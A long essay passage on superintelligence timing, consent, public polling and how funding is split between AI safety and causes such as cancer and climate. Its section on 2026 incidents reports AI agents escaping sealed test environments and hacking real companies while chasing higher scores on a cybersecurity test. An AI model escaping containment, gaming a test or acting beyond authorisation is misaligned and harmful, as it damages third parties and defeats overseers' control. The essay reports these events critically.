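The figure of ten million years also assumes that humanity would last a very long time if it survived AI. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *High risk, low reward*, which responds to people who think that extinction is quite likely this century and that reducing the risk is therefore astronomically valuable. He points out that if the danger stays high in every later century, humanity will probably not last long anyway.

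His simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same extinction risk, r. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, that is four centuries' worth. At 0.1%, it is 999.

If researchers halve this century's risk from 20% to 10%, they raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points. Survivors can expect only five centuries, including this one, so the gain is half a century. Halving a risk of 2% raises the chance of survival by only one point, but survivors can expect 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. The gains are equal because a higher risk makes a catastrophe easier to prevent but also shortens the future that survivors can expect.

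If the risk is 20% in every century, cutting it by one percentage point in this century is worth about five years of civilisation, while Bostrom's figure is ten million years. Thorstad also finds that even if civilisation's growth makes the value of each century rise with the square of its number, so that the tenth is worth 100 times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth only 4.5 times the present century.

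People who worry about existential risk often reply that we live in an unusually dangerous period, which will end once we learn to handle powerful technology. Thorstad finds that this reply can succeed if the period is short and the world afterwards is very safe. The table shows the value, in centuries of civilisation, of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
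|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, she has a 64% chance of surviving and should do all she can to improve her odds. If it lasts for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

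Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but he thinks they said little about how. Countries might reduce the risk by cooperating more closely. A country with 5% of the world's population has reason to count only a twentieth of the lives at stake, so a fully united world might value survival up to 20 times as much. But he thinks the risk would have to fall by far more than this could explain. Economic models in which richer societies spend more on safety also seem inadequate to him, because they treat consumption as the source of danger, while the risks from AI and engineered viruses come from new technology.

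Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, and this omission matters more to the debate about superintelligence than anything else in his argument. If an aligned superintelligence made later centuries as safe as the last row of the table, getting the launch right would again be worth far more than anything it delayed. If superintelligence instead led to a series of new dangers, his argument would apply, and the interests of people alive today would count for much more in deciding when to launch.

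### The old, the sick and the poor

Even people who count only the living disagree about timing, because some have more to lose than others. Bostrom finds that the old and the sick have most reason to want superintelligence soon, since they may die while others wait for it to become safer. People with hard lives also have less to lose and more to gain. Similarly, in Charles Jones's model, poorer people accept more risk in return for growth.

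The timing rule gives a rough estimate of how much the preferred launch date varies with age. With the same risk and safety progress as in the earlier example, and death rates typical of rich countries, an 80-year-old who wanted only to live as long as possible would launch after about three years, and a 30-year-old after about 25.

One way to settle such conflicts is to give priority to the worse off, so that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone with a worse life. If only one dose of a drug is left, it might give either of two patients five more healthy years. If one would otherwise die at 40 and the other at 85, this principle favours the one who would die at 40. Bostrom argues that the principle also favours launching superintelligence earlier, because it gives extra weight to the sick, the old and the poor. He adds that although poor countries have younger populations, people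 there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

Although the old have fewer years left, they have already had more, so it isn't obvious that they are worse off. In Bostrom's example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment, and there is only one dose. Bostrom thinks that having lived for less time doesn't by itself give the 10-year-old a stronger claim. He prefers to compare people's total lifespans. In rich countries this still tends to give the old priority, because children can expect to live longer thanks to decades of medical progress.

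Others think a person has had a full life by about 70, so dying at 30 is a tragedy but dying at 90 is not. This view would give more weight to the young and justify a considerably longer wait. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age only because illness and loneliness spoil them. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but the patients were considering only one more year, so it is weak evidence about the value of a 500th year.

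Many old people would also wait for the sake of their grandchildren. Bostrom expects this to make little difference overall, because many young people would want to hurry for the sake of their parents.

### Would the worst off receive the benefits?

The argument that hurrying AI development would help the poor depends on the poor getting the resulting treatments. Bostrom sets aside the question of who would benefit, though he notes that citizens of the leading country and the people behind a successful AI launch might gain most.

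The history of HIV treatment is a warning, because millions of poor people died before the drugs reached them. Drug combinations made the disease manageable in rich countries from 1996. At the end of 2003, according to the World Health Organization, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them, around 2% of those who needed them. Cheap generic versions then brought the price down from over $10,000 a year to around $100, and today roughly three-quarters of people with HIV worldwide get treatment.

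A similar delay would be worst for the people who are meant to benefit from moving fast. A 30-year-old in Malawi could wait another ten years for a treatment against ageing, but her 80-year-old grandmother would probably die before it arrived. Both would face the same risk of extinction on launch day as the people who got the treatment at once. If only 2% of a group ever got the treatment and the rest still had 40 years left to live, the highest extinction risk at which launching would raise the group's average lifespan would fall from 97% to about 40%.

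Superintelligence could make medicine very cheap to provide, since drugs often cost little to manufacture and AI doctors could work where there are no human ones. But the owner of a treatment might still charge a high price for it. Before the launch, governments could require companies to share medical discoveries or pay for treatment in poor countries. Without such a commitment, the poor would certainly bear the risk but might not get the benefit.

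Some commenters on Bostrom's paper feared an outcome worse than slow distribution, in which a few powerful people might align superintelligence with their own wishes and permanently dominate everyone else. Another commenter replied that owners of such machines would have no economic use for human servants. That removes one motive for oppression, but it also means people couldn't protect themselves by going on strike.

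### Who has agreed to the gamble?

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom's paper doesn't address consent. He wants at least "a solid majority of the world's population" to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity, because one person could then block it.

Häggström also thinks Bostrom misjudges what people want. He believes people would think it crazy to be asked whether they'd accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He calls it paternalism to reply that such people haven't understood their own interests, and says he can't support paternalism that offers people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

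In a related objection on the forum, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that people want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them, and that a count of healthy years leaves most of this out. He added that the patient in the surgery comparison seems to have no say, while a planner decides whether and when to operate.

Bostrom replied that his paper does discuss people's concern for their children, and that AI could help people understand the world. He granted that people may want humanity to survive, but said this belonged in the analysis he had set aside. On consent, he answered that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but a doctor can still work out the risks to inform that decision. Similarly, one can ask which launch date would serve people best without settling who should choose it. He expects the real decision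 to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks the most useful question is how people could influence it.

This answers Kulveit's charge that the analysis takes the decision away from people, but it doesn't show how to get their consent, which is needed even when the odds are known.

Habryka and Bostrom also disagreed about how much people care about future generations. Habryka said that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their present citizens, and that public debt may leave future generations worse off overall. Habryka agreed that people care less about the future than about the present, but said this is very different from indifference to extinction. He expects that almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had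 become infertile, even if everyone alive could live out a happy life.

Another commenter cited research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, who found that people asked a simple question did not rate extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. Many more did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. People's concern for the distant future seems real but easy to overlook, so the wording of the question could affect the result of a vote on superintelligence.

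Requiring consent can also do harm. If a majority voted to wait, patients who might have been saved would die because of a decision they opposed, and they could say that they never consented to waiting either. Häggström's rule treats building superintelligence differently from delaying it. The reason to do so is that people who are outvoted on a delay can try again next year, if they are still alive, while nobody can reverse an extinction. But a patient who dies during the delay can't reverse it either, so the rule needs more defence than Häggström's essay gives it.

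People would also have to consent to a particular level of risk. Someone who accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe hasn't accepted a 20% chance, and AI experts' estimates differ by more than that.

### What recent polls asked

Recent polls are only indirect evidence of whether people would consent, because pollsters asked about hopes, fears and priorities, not about what chance of extinction people would accept in return for a cure for cancer.

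The largest of these surveys, Anthropic's poll of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, found that 48% put curing cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three uses for AI, according to Coinlive. Asked about their fears, 64% named job loss. Only 15% trusted AI companies to steer the technology, and 71% wanted the government involved in overseeing it. These answers are consistent with wanting either a fast launch under public control or a long delay.

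The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that two-thirds of US adults surveyed thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. "Likely" here means a chance of 61% or more. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and the condition about safeguards makes the statement easier to agree with.

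*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. So only about 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue, hardly more than the 6% among all voters.

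The headline's "don't care" is an overstatement. Voters could choose only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent may put prices first while still wanting strict limits on AI. Some may have used "likely" loosely, or thought that extinction was centuries away. The poll suggests that politicians face little pressure from voters over the risk, but it isn't evidence that voters accept the risk.

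A survey of AI researchers who belong to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence included a question that came closer to a trade-off. Of the 475 respondents, 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23% chose AGI. But the question didn't define an acceptable balance, so people who would tolerate very different risks could give the same answer.

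Americans have become more negative about AI. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* reports polls in which people could choose between a statement that AI is a benefit and one that it is a risk. The share choosing benefit fell from about 52% in 2020 to 43% in 2026, while the share choosing risk rose from about 33% to 49%. People aged 18 to 24 were more likely than other adults to see AI as a risk. This fits Bostrom's finding that the young have most to lose from haste, but they may have had other reasons. In the same polling, they were also more likely to worry that today's children would grow up worse off because of a shortage of jobs.

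## How should money and people be divided?

Even people who agree on how long to wait for superintelligence have to decide what to fund in the meantime. A donor with $1 million could support cancer research, clean energy, a Mars rocket or AI safety.

### Ranking the next dollar

80,000 Hours ranks problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability, which other writers call tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already gets, and tractability is how much progress extra work would bring. They combine into a simple formula:

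value of an extra dollar = S × T / R.

S is the benefit of solving the whole problem, and R is what people already spend on it. T is the percentage of the problem that 1% more spending would solve.

Suppose a common disease takes away 10 million years of healthy life each year, and its researchers have $10 billion. A rarer disease takes away 5 million years, but its researchers have only $100 million. If T is 0.1 for both, an extra $1 million saves 100 years of healthy life when spent on the common disease and 5,000 when spent on the rarer one, because it increases the larger budget by 0.01% and the smaller by 1%. If progress on the rarer disease were 100 times harder, the money would save only 50 years there and would do more good if spent on the common disease.

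This ranking applies only to the next dollar, because R grows as money arrives. If T stays at 0.1 for both diseases, the best split of the whole $10.1 billion is $6.7 billion for the common disease and $3.4 billion for the rarer one. The rarer disease gets only a third of the total, even though the next dollar would have done 50 times as much good there. A ranking for people has the same limit. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, looks for problems where "an extra person" can have the greatest impact, which doesn't imply that every oncologist should change jobs.

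Choices within a field can matter just as much. 80,000 Hours cites a comparison of health treatments by how much ill health each prevents per dollar, measured in years of life weighted by their quality (QALYs). The best treatments, such as childhood vaccinations, were about 60 times as cost-effective as the median. The original analysis exaggerated the top result, but the best treatments were still far ahead after corrections.

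### What each goal gets now

Nobody publishes comparable totals for the four goals. The clearest figure for cancer research is the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute, which leaves out drug companies, charities and other countries. For climate, the Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted $1.9 trillion from all sources for 2023, while 80,000 Hours uses $1.6 trillion. Much of this climate money is commercial investment in projects such as solar farms, so the $6 billion to $10 billion a year from philanthropy is a better guide for donors.

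SpaceX doesn't separately report its spending on settling Mars. Musk said in 2023 that the company would spend about $2 billion that year on Starship, but the rocket is also meant to launch satellites and land on the Moon.

The figures for AI safety are even worse, because AI companies don't publish what they spend on it. Leading developers and philanthropists set up an AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with just over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which also covers cybersecurity and the effects of AI on children, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. Some announced sums aren't cash. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the British government is paying £100 million,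 while OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits and access to their models.

The staffing figure below for cancer is the membership of the American Association for Cancer Research, and the one for climate is the IEA's count of clean-energy jobs.

| Goal | Money a year | People | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer research | $7.2 billion, one US agency (2026) | More than 58,000 (2024) | Solid for that agency, but no world total; many researchers aren't members |
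| Climate | $1.9 trillion in all (2023); $6–10 billion from philanthropy (2024) | About 35 million (2023) | Mostly commercial investment and ordinary energy jobs |
| Mars settlement | About $2 billion on Starship (2023) | No count | Very weak: an old forecast for a rocket with several uses |
| AI safety | No total; over $130 million from one foundation (2026) | About 1,000 on alignment and control (around 2025) | Very weak: company spending unknown, rough head count |

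These figures are so rough that only very large differences between them mean much. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, which would be 750 million over 75 years. That is close to the expected number of deaths from AI on Ord's estimate, but 25 times the number on the superforecasters' estimate.

Even on that lower estimate, the next dollar could do more good in AI safety if cancer research gets more than 25 times as much money and the two fields are equally tractable. Cancer research probably does get that much more once drug companies' spending is included. Equal tractability is harder to defend, because cancer researchers can point to falling death rates and AI safety researchers have no equivalent evidence of progress.

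Climate gets so much money that an extra dollar changes little on average, but it also has neglected areas, such as finance for solar power in Africa. The formula fits Mars badly because it assumes that each dollar brings some progress. A settlement that can make 90% of what it needs still fails if supply ships stop coming, so the early billions buy almost no insurance unless somebody also pays for the rest.

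### What is it worth to reduce the risk from AI?

Charles Jones used a growth model to ask how much danger people should accept in return for wealth and longer lives. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks what society should pay to make it safer.

Jones starts by comparing AI risk with Covid. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's economic output, largely by limiting their activities, to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so similar spending might be justified. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. People also had good reason to think that staying at home would protect them, but there is much less evidence that AI safety research works.

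His main argument uses the value of a statistical life, which is the total people pay for small cuts in their risk of death that together prevent one death on average. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk by one in 10,000, that value is $10 million, roughly the figure US government agencies use. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output.

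But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. A programme that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9% is worth $10,000 a person, and one that lowers it to 0.999% is worth $100. If the research doesn't lower the risk at all, it is worth nothing, however large the risk is.

Jones therefore has to assume how much safety money can buy. In his model, people spend part of their income on reducing the risk for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. In the main case, if their spending adds up to x years of output, the remaining risk is

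0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ˣ.

The risk starts at 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and each full year of output spent halves what remains of that removable half. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year. Over ten years, that adds up to 1.58 years of output and lowers the risk to 0.67%.

He then ran 10 million simulations with different values, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. The best share of output averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. These results ignore future generations. Counting future people equal in number to everyone alive today raises the average to 18.4%.

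These shares seem too high by Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would cut the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of income, which makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should.

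With matching units, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The 15.8% would be right if the initial risk were 10%, the same as Ord's estimate for the next century. If the risk were 5%, the AI researchers' median, the best share would be 8.3%. If the risk is below about 2.4%, people who care only about themselves should spend nothing. If they also count one future generation, as Jones does, they should spend about 2.6% of output even when the risk is 1%.

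How effective the spending is matters as much as the size of the risk. In a quick version of his calculation, Jones assumed a 1% risk and that raising spending by 1% would cut that risk by a ten-thousandth. In slides from July 2025, he made the spending ten times as effective and the risk a tenth as large, so the recommended spending stayed at 1.8% of output. He listed both the effectiveness of safety spending and its current level as open questions.

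A smaller budget can be worthwhile with a smaller reduction in risk. If the United States spent 0.1% of its output on AI safety for ten years, or about $28 billion a year, the total would be $850 a person. That would be worthwhile if it lowered everyone's risk by 0.0085 percentage points, but in Jones's main case it would lower the risk by only about 0.0035 points. This estimate may be too low, because his curve makes the first dollars hardly more effective than later ones, and in a field of about 1,000 people the best projects may still lack money.

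Jones also asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. AI companies keep the profits from the risks they take, while everyone shares the danger, so they have reason to spend too little on safety. A 1% tax on the $540 billion that Javorsky expected companies to invest in 2026 would raise $5.4 billion.

### Shulman and Thornley's case without the far future

Governments already use such calculations to decide whether a safer road is worth its cost. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, into a total of about 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, an American has about a 1% chance of dying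 in such a disaster in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

They propose that the US government spend up to $400 billion over a decade on reducing these risks. Most of the money would go to defences against pandemics, such as vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion. They assume the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

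Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the cut would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At the US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life, $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefits might come only at the end of the decade, so Shulman and Thornley discount them by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today.

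The weakest number is the 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and give 0.5 points as their own best estimate, but both figures are guesses. The package breaks even at about 0.06 points. Per dollar, they assume a cut in the risk of death about 11 times as large as Jones does in his main case. That difference is enough to explain why their package passes and his doesn't when both are measured in the same units.

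The case for their pandemic defences doesn't depend on estimates of extinction risk. Covid cost the United States around $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the defences would cost. AI safety has no comparable record of past losses, but its share of the package is small. By the same method, spending $10 billion on AI safety breaks even if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000.

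Shulman and Thornley chose cost-benefit analysis because they think the usual argument from future generations demands too much of people today. If losing those generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should accept almost any hardship now for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, or regulate technology so cautiously that people miss out on cures for diseases. Voters would reject such a government. Under cost-benefit analysis, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them, and Shulman and Thornley expect this to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on future generations would.

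Counting only the benefits to one country also leaves out most of the people a programme would protect. A $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost more than a conservative estimate of its value to Americans, but it could be a good investment if several countries shared the cost.

### How the OpenAI Foundation divides its money

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, funds work on curing diseases and on protecting people from AI. It committed $25 billion to the two causes in October 2025, when OpenAI completed a corporate restructuring, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. As of that December, it hadn't said how quickly it would spend the money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025).

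In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation promised to give away $1 billion within a year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* lists disease, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes as the areas to be funded, but does not give amounts for each. Altman gave reasons for funding both cures and protection, according to Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm*. He called new science, such as cures for diseases, perhaps the most important way to improve life in the long term, and wrote that no company could deal with AI's new threats alone.

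The grants since then favour health. They include $100 million for Alzheimer's research in April and more than $125 million for scientific datasets in September, announced in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026). In August the Foundation gave another $100 million to an organisation that helps people get treatment for hepatitis C, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*. These grants total at least $325 million, about 2.5 times the $130 million that Zaremba reported for AI resilience. He wrote before the August and September health grants and promised more for resilience, so the year's final ratio may differ.

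The ranking method seems to favour resilience, because $100 million adds little to the world's spending on disease but could greatly expand research on controlling AI. But some health grants also fund neglected work. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that nobody has enough incentive to pay for certain datasets that would help everyone. One grant, which Entrevue puts at $40 million, will pay the University of North Carolina to measure which targets appear on the surface of tumours and how strongly patients' immune systems react to them. Designers of personalised cancer vaccines must now predict much of this from genetic sequences. The data would help existing AI tools as well as any later superintelligence.

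The hepatitis C grant doesn't depend on new AI, because drugs that cure most patients already exist. The Foundation hasn't said how much of the resilience programme's $130 million is for AI model safety, so outsiders can't tell how much it spends on preventing loss of control.

By December the Foundation had $167 billion in assets, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report on a tax filing. Its $25 billion commitment is about 15% of those assets. At $1 billion a year, or 0.6% of assets, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend that commitment, longer than many forecasters expect to wait for AGI. But much of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI that it can't quickly turn into cash. The stake also gives the Foundation, which funds AI safety,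 a financial interest in OpenAI's rapid growth.

### Altman's choice between cancer and tutoring

Computing power can be scarce even when money isn't. In his September 2025 essay "Abundant Intelligence", Altman wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to provide a personal tutor for every student on Earth. If there weren't enough for both, people would have to choose. He thought nobody would want to make that choice, so he proposed building much more capacity, eventually adding a gigawatt every week.

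He is right that a shortage forces choices, since a chip running a tutor can't simulate a protein at the same time. But he gave no evidence that 10 gigawatts would cure cancer, and having less might not delay medicine much. In the earlier example, a drug takes 7.5 years if AI makes discovery ten times faster. If half the computing power went to tutoring and AI made discovery only five times faster, the drug would take eight years, which is six months longer.

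OpenAI put the cost of 10 gigawatts of data centres at about $500 billion for its Stargate project. Governments that subsidise data centres could spend that money on clinical trials or teachers instead. New capacity might not go to either of Altman's goals, because companies can earn more from advertising or office software.

His example also leaves out safety research, which needs computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team the following May, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. Unless companies reserve computing power for safety in advance, products and new models can use all of it, however much the companies build.

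### Invented probabilities and present needs

AlgorithmWatch's objection to personal estimates of AI risk applies even more strongly to budgets, which also require a guess about how much the spending will reduce that risk. Shulman and Thornley admit that AI researchers' answers in one survey changed implausibly when the questions were worded slightly differently. They reply that the estimates often only need to exceed a low threshold. A government considering $10 billion for AI safety needs to know whether the money would cut the risk by at least one in 65,000, not whether the risk is 3% or 10%.

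That reply can justify too much, because almost any project might have a one in 65,000 chance of preventing disaster. Funders should therefore ask how a project would reduce the risk and what evidence would show that it had failed. For example, a team could hide a known flaw in a model and measure how often a new test detects it. The result would be a reason to expand or end the project, though it wouldn't measure the chance of catastrophe.

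Spending on AI safety is harder to justify when compared with helping people who need it now. 80,000 Hours says that some charities can save a child's life for about $3,000. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package, if it cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, would save five million lives worldwide on average, or one for every $80,000. A donor who values everyone alive today equally, and believes those figures, should give to the children's charities first. To match them, $10 billion for AI safety would have to cut the risk by about 0.07 points, more than 40 times the reduction needed to pass the US government's test.

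The charities couldn't keep saving lives for $3,000 each if they had unlimited money, so this argument is also about where to give the next dollar. It doesn't show that rich governments should neglect AI safety either. 80,000 Hours estimates that these governments already pay more than $1 million to save a life at home, so they can fund both the charities and AI safety by cutting spending that achieves less.

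### Skills and mixed portfolios

People are harder to move than money. Suppose the average worker does ten times as much good in AI safety as in cancer research, but an experienced oncologist would be only 5% as effective at AI safety as the average worker there. She would do half as much good after switching, so she should stay where she is. A software engineer at a cancer charity might be 80% as effective, and so do eight times as much good by switching. The ranking is therefore most useful to students and people with general skills. Other fields need non-specialists too. 80,000 Hours says that work on pandemics most needs people who can build organisations and engineer equipment, including people with no training in biology.

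When nobody knows which goal matters most, a large funder is usually right to fund them all, because the best projects in each field run out and the next ones achieve less. A foundation that spent $25 billion on 1,000 AI safety researchers would have to spend $25 million on each. But diminishing returns don't justify equal shares, and they matter little to someone giving $1,000, who can choose one cause and leave other donors to fund the rest.

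A mixed portfolio also protects against being wrong about how soon superintelligence will arrive. If it is far away, cancer data and cheaper clean energy will still be useful, and if it is close, some people will already be working on how to control it. Having several independent funders strengthens this protection, because a government, a small charity and a foundation that owns part of an AI company are less likely to make the same mistake than three programmes under one board.

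## Can the goals wait in practice?

One way to resolve the conflict is for companies to make AI safe before people use it for cancer, the climate and everything else. Nobody would have to choose between a cure and human survival, but patients would have to wait. The plan works only if the goals can wait and the companies and countries building AI are willing to wait. In 2026 people inside the AI companies began asking for ways to slow down, which made the willingness of companies and countries to wait a practical question.

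### What an aligned superintelligence could take over

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse examine this plan in detail, starting with the simplest argument for it. According to that argument, a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over and no other problem will matter, while an aligned one can solve the other problems, so alignment is the only thing worth working on now.

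MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems, including the search for new drugs, can be left for later AI. Suppose a chemist needs ten years to find a drug by hand, and after four years an AI arrives that can find it in a month. Unless she gets lucky and finds the drug before the AI arrives, her work brings it forward by a month at most. They would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later, because they expect the technology to arrive late.

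The argument fits the search for drugs better than the rest of medicine. No future AI can record how patients responded to treatment in 2027 if nobody did so at the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves recommend collecting good data now, because it would let people train useful AI sooner. The argument also depends on the AI arriving soon. If it takes 40 years and a chemist stops work to wait for it, patients will get the drug 30 years later than if the chemist had continued.

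Other problems can't wait because they will arrive before superintelligence can help. For example, a small group might use a moderately capable AI to seize a government. Any superintelligence built later would belong to that group, so nobody else could use it to restore the old balance of power.

Some opportunities will also close early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027, and note that the last important one has lasted almost 60 years. They worry that the first company or country to claim resources beyond Earth could turn a brief technological lead into permanent dominance. Limits on such claims therefore have to be in place before mining starts, which makes the law governing a Mars settlement more urgent than the settlement itself.

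A deal between rivals is also possible only while neither knows who will win the race. Today the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and wealth to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

### Ord's order of priorities

Toby Ord's ordering covers a much longer period. In *The Precipice* (2020), he rejects a "grand strategy of haste". The expansion of the universe puts some galaxies permanently out of reach every year, but Ord estimates that humanity would lose only about one part in five billion of its potential for each year of delay. Over a century, it would lose about one part in 50 million.

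Ord proposes three phases, which *What is existential security* sets out, quoting his book at length. Humanity would first reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. People would then work out what kind of future they want, during a period Ord calls the long reflection. They would commit to their largest aims, such as settling other stars, only after that.

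The risk has to keep falling because, as in Thorstad's model, a constant risk limits how long humanity can expect to last. At a constant 1% per century, humanity could expect to last only about 5% as long as it already has. But if the risk began at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, the risks over all future centuries would add up to about 10%, leaving humanity a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

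This is a good argument for postponing Altman's "discovery of all of physics" or the settlement of distant galaxies. It is a much weaker argument for asking someone with cancer to wait, because one generation's deaths barely affect a calculation that covers billions of years. Ord's ordering doesn't require doctors or medical researchers to stop work, so the patients who lose from the delay are those whose cure depends on the dangerous kind of AI.

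It also isn't clear that the first phase can end without advanced AI. Bostrom suggests people might need an aligned superintelligence to control engineered viruses, in which case they would have to take the AI risk to reach security. And somebody has to decide when the world is safe enough to move on. Without an agreed test, people could extend the first phase forever or declare it over too soon.

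### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents made the question of pace urgent. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable model for just over two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic's Claude broke out of a supposedly sealed test and got into the systems of three real companies, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. The UK's AI Security Institute has since documented more unauthorised actions by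 both companies' models. People also misused the models. Militants in northern Yemen used Claude's coding tools while developing guidance software for rockets. Claude refused many but not all of their requests, and the militants failed to develop the weapons.

### From a letter to a slowdown

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that AI that automates AI research might improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, as quoted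 by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signatories haven't asked any company to slow down yet, so their proposal wouldn't delay any cures. It would let governments act quickly if the danger grew, because inspectors could already tell whether a data centre was training a new model, which would save months of argument.

The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wanted to go further. On 4 September they called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. In their letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), they asked the companies to cooperate until safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for more capable systems. They set no end date, so the delay could be short or very long.

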